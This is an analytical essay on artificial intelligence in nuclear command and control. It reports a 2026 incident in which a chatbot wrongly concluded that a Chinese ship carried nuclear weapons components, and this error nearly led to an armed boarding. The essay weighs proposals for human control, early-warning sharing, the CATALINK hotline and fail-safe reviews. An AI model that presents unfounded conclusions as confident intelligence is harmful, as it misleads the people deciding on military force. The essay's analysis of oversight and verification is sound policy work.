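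An incident in spring 2026 shows how an AI error can pass through a real military. Biddle (2026) discusses it for The Intercept in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and Schuler (2026) gives more detail in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Both rely on CNN's original story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), so neither independently confirms the incident. CNN cited four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

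According to Schuler, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot during the war with Iran about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials called off the operation when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

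One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", and Biddle writes that it could have led to human extinction. Both claims are speculative. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a serious provocation, but nobody was considering a nuclear launch and the chatbot had no part in NC3. People also make false claims about weapons programmes without AI.

Still, the case supports Shanahan's concern about systems at the edge of nuclear command. People made every formal decision, from asking the question to sending the aircraft. The standard format apparently made a chatbot's mistake look like ordinary intelligence, and CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying such material. Officials caught the error because they could go back to the original data before anyone boarded the ship, but a leader facing a missile warning might not have time to do that.

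### Better warning and more time

Some objections apply directly to Hayes's argument because they concern warning and advice. Depp and Scharre think AI, used properly, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making a state's forces more likely to survive a first strike. If so, keeping AI out also carries a risk, since a false alarm that better software would have caught could start a war.

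Scharre himself has given perhaps the best reply. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a debate in which he opposed even a limited role for AI in nuclear command. He pointed out that there is no nuclear war data to train it on. A system might predict accurately in peacetime and then fail in its first real crisis, after its users had stopped checking it. He also claimed that AI cannot adapt to novelty, which now looks too sweeping because recent models handle many problems unlike those in their training. But the lack of data remains a serious problem even for a much better model, because nobody can measure how often it would misjudge a real nuclear crisis.

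Human analysts have the same lack of experience, so it is mainly a reason to keep independent checks on both. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of requiring two separately trained AI systems, though the second system would help less if both had learned from the same simulated attacks.

Scharre's opponent in the debate was Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer. She argued that software that classifies a missile and predicts its path faster would shorten the time spent working out what is happening and leave the leader more time to decide. Hayes did not address this reply to his doubts about speed in 2015, and it is strongest when warning is shortest. If a missile is ten minutes away and assessment takes eight minutes, as it did in 1979 by one account, the leader has two minutes to decide. If AI cut the assessment to two minutes, the leader would have eight.

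The gain depends on leaders actually getting those minutes. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". A military that wants faster decisions may use the saved time to respond sooner. Adversaries can also reduce the time available. Singer warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely partly on AI, could cut the time for a decision to single-digit minutes. Slovic and Lin's worry about a flood of information also conflicts with Mineiro's hope that software will reduce it.

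Her argument seems most convincing for narrow tasks such as calculating a flight path, where the laws of physics limit the possible answers and an officer can check the result against radar. It is much weaker for predicting what an adversary intends. If the AI guesses wrong, a faster answer may only mean that the leader believes the wrong guess for longer.

### Automatic threats and reluctant leaders

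The deterrence argument applies only to fully automatic launch. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side could retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that fires regardless might make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their 2030 scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Schwartz and Horowitz randomly varied whether people controlled the launch or a system would fire automatically if it detected an intervention.

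Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and suggest that uncertainty about a machine may have frightened the members more than a higher estimate of the risk did. They told participants that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that it was not bluffing.

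Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system. They note that others have argued for an American dead hand, but they prefer making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. None of this refutes Hayes, since a system can deter well and still fail by accident. In the Estonia scenario, a false sensor reading could start a nuclear war, with no one in Petrov's position to doubt it.

Singer predicts the opposite, that leaders will never hand over the decision. He argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is a good reason to think fully automatic launch is unlikely, though Perimeter shows that a state can come close to it when it fears losing its leaders.

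Singer's argument is weaker as an answer to Hayes. Singer also says that leaders would not blindly follow AI against their own judgment, but AI could already have shaped that judgment. Nobody in the Chinese ship case appears to have thought that a chatbot was in charge. Singer partly accepts this risk, since much of his essay is about how AI could lead people into war through deception, overconfidence and speed.

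In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department's main interests include planning and intelligence analysis, the kind of work that produced the false report about the ship.

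## What does Hayes propose, and what have governments done?

Hayes closed his 2018 lecture with a list of "possible antidotes" to failures in nuclear command, including a code of conduct for NC3, a network for sharing early warning data, a duty to disobey illegal launch orders, and a trade of warheads for better command systems. Workshops the Nautilus Institute helped run in 2019 added a new kind of hotline. Hayes did not write his list with AI in mind, and most entries are only a line or a slide long. Some would still limit AI, mainly at the launch stage. Governments have also concentrated their promises on that stage.

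### A code of conduct for nuclear command

Hayes presents the code as a parallel to the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, under which states voluntarily announce missile launches in advance. None of the rules Hayes proposes mentions AI. He lists them without explaining them, so the reasons and the effects on AI in this table are inferences from his wider argument.

| Rule | Failure it could prevent | Effect on AI |
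|---|---|---|
| Do not target another state's high command | A leader who fears losing control launches early | Indirect: removes one reason to build a system like Perimeter |
| Keep nuclear and conventional communications apart | A fault or attack in a conventional war spreads to nuclear forces | Could keep AI tools on conventional networks away from nuclear ones |
| Do not attack the satellites, links and computers that NC3 relies on | A state loses its sensors and assumes the worst | Could cover tampering with a warning model |
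| Do not take countermeasures that shorten decision time | A leader rushes into launching on a false alarm | Could rule out AI that speeds up a launch |
| Name an accountable national authority | Nobody knows who can order or stop a launch | Software could not be that authority |
| Require two people for every launch decision and step | One mistaken or irrational person starts a war | Rules out fully automatic launch |

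Another rule would keep nuclear weapons away from command posts and warning sites. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the American early warning base at Thule in Greenland. If one of the weapons had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the loss of the radar for the start of an attack.

The two-person rule would restrict AI the most, but the United States would find it hard to accept. American launch crews already work in pairs, while the president can order a launch alone. According to Hayes and colleagues, participants in the 2019 Stanford workshop noted an urgent need to reconsider command by a single person with little or no consultation. A second person adds little protection, however, if both people are reading the same AI summary.

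The rule on decision time is ambiguous. Hayes may use "countermeasures" to mean only what a state does to a rival's NC3, in which case the rule would not limit how a state automates its own. If the rule also covers a state's own system, it would still be unclear whether software that assesses an alarm faster gives the leader more time to decide or simply brings the launch forward.

Militaries also plan to do some of the things the code would forbid. Bracken, quoted by the Nautilus Institute and its partners, said that militaries fully expect and plan to attack enemy communications, without accounting for the effect on escalation. Hayes notes that the same Chinese personnel operate both conventional and nuclear forces. Separating the two would be expensive and would sacrifice some military efficiency. A government that signed the code would not have to show anyone its target list. The Hague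 precedent is only mildly encouraging, since China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan had not joined that code when Hayes gave the lecture.

### Sharing early warning data

A state could catch more false alarms if it could see what other countries' sensors were reporting. The United States and Russia have tried to arrange this. Over the new year of 2000, they ran a temporary joint centre in Colorado Springs, in case the date change caused computer faults. In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow to share data on missile and space rocket launches and store advance notices of them. It never opened, and by 2015 Hayes considered it dead or close to it.

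Hayes would replace it with a network of two-way exchanges that includes states without nuclear weapons. He models this network on the international system of notices that warn pilots of hazards, which works without a single central office. He also suggests a parallel network run by civil society, especially cities.

In principle, this answers Carter's worry about common failure modes. Another country's satellite has different hardware, software and staff, so it is unlikely to share a fault with one's own. But an attacker would have a strong reason to report that its sensors had detected nothing, so a rival's reassurance is least reliable when a leader suspects that rival of attacking. Data from a third country would be more convincing, which is a good argument for the wider membership Hayes proposes, although few countries have satellites that can detect a launch. Members would also be more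 likely to make the same mistake if several of them bought the same AI model to interpret their data.

The information also has to reach the right people. An international notice that reached only a foreign ministry would not have helped the radar operators at Moorestown in 1962. The civil society network seems the weakest part of the proposal, because alarm from a network of worried cities might feed into early warning. Hayes shows how public alarm could do this, using the example of a Trident missile test off Los Angeles in November 2015 that set off intense speculation on social media.

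### CATALINK

A hotline would let a leader ask the other side directly what it was doing. Eric Grosse, a former vice-president for security engineering at Google, proposed a very simple one at the January 2019 workshop, and the Nautilus Institute and its partners developed the idea into CATALINK.

Before any crisis, representatives of two leaders would meet in person to exchange encryption keys. When one leader needed to send a message, an operator would type a short text into a "Puck", a small computer with as few parts as possible. The Puck would encrypt the text and pass it to ROCCS, a permanently active network of relays. ROCCS could use satellites, cables or radio, or pass the message from ship to ship if the usual networks failed. The other leader's Puck would decrypt the text and return a receipt.

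Every part of the Puck would be open source, down to the processor, so that each country could inspect the design and build the device in factories it trusts. The core of its operating system would be seL4, which comes with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. This approach fits Hayes's argument about complexity, because the designers want a system small enough for people to check completely instead of trying to make a large one reliable.

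A leader could use CATALINK to question an alarming assessment from an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists AI-generated audio and video among the new threats to crisis communication, and CATALINK's text messages should be much harder to fake than a call because they depend on keys exchanged in person.

CATALINK's main weakness is speed. The Nautilus Institute and its partners estimate that starting the device, then writing, sending and reading a message, would take about ten minutes at best. A submarine-launched missile could land sooner. Translating and agreeing on messages in advance could save much of the ten minutes, but CATALINK would still be more useful for calming a crisis before any alarm, or for ending a war, than for checking a warning of incoming missiles.

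Encryption also proves only who sent a message, not whether the message is true. An attacker would write "We have not launched anything" just as an innocent government would.

The Institute for Security and Technology, which now runs the project, describes CATALINK as separate from any state's NC3, but expects the devices to need connections to at least a handful of national systems to work best. Each connection would add another place where faults could enter and would reduce the simplicity that makes the design attractive.

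### What became of CATALINK

The 2020 plan was quick and fairly cheap. The organizers estimated that a prototype Puck would cost $10–12 million and be ready within a year. Their figures for each stage add up to $18–22 million for ROCCS over two years, after which they hoped to launch the network with nine to fourteen states.

That has not happened. Germany gave the project a grant in 2022, and in January 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology announced that German and Swiss support would continue through 2027. The designers have added a "Broker", which chooses the best route for each message, and have published prototype code. The institute and the European Leadership Network once wrote that the project was past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. But the institute's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) still lists technical development and design as future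 work, asks for more state supporters, and names no nuclear-armed state as a backer.

The idea of better crisis communication has won more government support than the CATALINK device. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026), 50 countries supported a Swiss statement on reducing nuclear risk, and a group that included the United States and Britain called for crisis-proof communication lines. In the same article, the institute calls CATALINK a blueprint and concedes that the political moment for a multilateral channel "may feel far off".

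The obstacle seems to be mostly political. In 2023, South Korea, Japan and the United States set up a hotline between their national security advisers in about three months, but they were already friendly and did not need a device that enemies could trust.

### Refusing an illegal order

Hayes asks what principles, if any, would justify a launch crew member in refusing to fire. Besides Petrov, Arkhipov and Bassett, he names Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who lost his career after asking during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

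Hayes sketches a legal test for whether an order is "manifestly illegal", based on military necessity, proportionality and the distinction between civilians and soldiers. He draws on *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, a 2017 article by the law professor Anthony Colangelo. Hayes and colleagues also list the duty to disobey unlawful orders among the laws of war that apply to NC3.

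This could stop a leader who ordered an unprovoked attack on a city. It would help much less with a false alarm, because an order to retaliate might look lawful if everyone believed the attack was real. Launch crews also may not know the target or the reason for the order, so they could hardly judge whether the strike was proportionate. One crew's refusal may not be enough if other crews can fire the same missiles.

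Senior officers are better placed to refuse than launch crews, since they hear the assessment and see the options. But they would also be most exposed to automation bias, and their legal judgment would only be as good as the facts the software gave them. If a state replaced its launch crews with software, nobody at that stage could refuse an order.

### Fewer warheads and more time

The last antidote is to "trade smaller arsenals" for upgraded NC3. Hayes does not explain who would trade with whom, but his reasoning is probably on an earlier slide. There he adds Carter's rough figure of 730 important American command sites to the 794 missiles and bombers the United States planned to keep in 2018, for a total of 1,524 targets. Aiming two warheads at each would take 3,048 warheads, far more than the 1,862 Hayes gives for Russia. He concludes that when arsenals shrink, adding command posts and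 links that can survive an attack is a powerful way to protect the system.

The calculation overcounts targets, because it counts 280 submarine missiles separately although each submarine carries many of them. But an attacker would still need 2,368 warheads for the 454 land-based missiles and 730 command sites alone, so Hayes's conclusion holds. An attacker who wanted only to paralyse the command system could aim 286 warheads at the 143 most important sites, but this would still leave the airborne command posts, which Carter considered critical.

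A command system that could survive an attack would make it easier for a leader to wait, reducing the pressure to launch on warning or to automate retaliation. One problem is that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic warheads, has expired without a successor, so Hayes's numbers may not last. Another is that more command posts and links make the system more complex, and Hayes's summary of Sagan's lessons includes avoiding needless redundancy. He does not say how to make the system survivable without adding this complexity.

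Taking land-based missiles off launch on warning would address the time problem more directly. The idea appears in the lecture alongside a proposal for timers that would delay a launch, as one of Sagan's lessons rather than one of Hayes's own antidotes. A state could change its plans so that it never fires on sensor data alone, or alter the missiles so that they need hours to prepare. Either change would loosen the tight coupling between warning and launch.

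Changing plans is quick and free, but a leader could reverse the change in a moment and a rival could not verify it. Physical changes are more convincing, but two states racing to undo them in a crisis could badly alarm each other. Hayes and colleagues report from the 2019 workshop that rethinking the purpose of NC3 would almost certainly make launch under attack a lower priority, except in a sustained crisis. But that exception covers the most dangerous case, because a leader is most likely to believe a false alarm during a sustained crisis.

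### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks on messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Congress set no test for when software has compromised a safeguard.

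A wider attempt failed in May 2026 at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Proposals for human control over NC3 had unusually broad support at first, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). One draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* reports that the next draft replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

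Even if the wording on AI had been kept, it would not have been adopted, because the conference ended without any agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that this was largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. They also found that the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty had worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. That makes it harder to blame Russia alone for the general weakness of the text, though Flatoff and Kimball do not discuss the wording on AI.

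The United States and China kept talking, and after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is closer to Hayes's concerns than most pledges about AI, because it could help commanders check what they think they are seeing. So far the militaries have only promised to write it, and Xinhua's list of results does not mention nuclear command.

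Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. As Bessent described it, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions that use AI, but it only requires humans to be "involved", which is weaker than "control".

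A president could rely heavily on an AI model and still keep these pledges. Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data, reports a 95 percent chance of attack and ranks three responses, and the president picks the first one two minutes later. This would satisfy the 2024 statement and Bessent's version of the 2026 one, because a person makes the decision and people carry it out. It would probably satisfy section 1638 too, unless someone could show that the model had weakened a safeguard. If a second person agreed to the launch, it might even satisfy Hayes's two-person rule. None of these standards requires the president to see the satellite and radar readings separately, know how often the model is wrong, or hear from an analyst who has not seen the model's answer.

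### What a state could prove, and what it could do alone

Even with better wording, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, and satellites can photograph them, but a state could show inspectors one version of its software and install another after they left. The same computer can run a simple display or a model that recommends a strike. A state would also be reluctant to open its warning software to a rival, who could learn how to fool it. CATALINK can be open source because its design, unlike a warning system's, contains no military secrets.

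A ban on automatic launch is slightly easier to check, because a state could show that people must turn keys or connect parts by hand before its missiles can launch. But that would not show how the launch order was made.

States can take some steps without trusting each other, such as making their retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Schwartz and Horowitz prefer this to automatic launch, and it would also reduce the pressure to automate warning. It requires no inspection and serves the state's own interests. However, it is expensive, and much harder for a country with few weapons or little territory. Rivals may also be working to make those forces vulnerable again.

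The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, has called on all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own weapons and command systems for ways that an accident, a cyberattack or a false warning could lead to nuclear use. The United States did one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. Such reviews may be the most practical of the proposals, because a state can do them in secret and fix what it finds without admitting anything to an enemy.

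A useful review of AI would trace every point at which a model's output can reach a nuclear briefing, including through tools that nobody considers part of NC3. It would also include exercises in which the model gave wrong answers with high confidence, to test whether anyone noticed. The reviewers would need enough independence to report bad news, which Sagan's lessons also call for. Participants at the 2019 workshop suggested sharing some of the results as a "worst practice guide", so that newer nuclear states could learn from the mistakes of older ones. Without some sharing, a national review cannot do much about the meta-system, because each state would examine only its own systems and not how they might interact dangerously with another state's.
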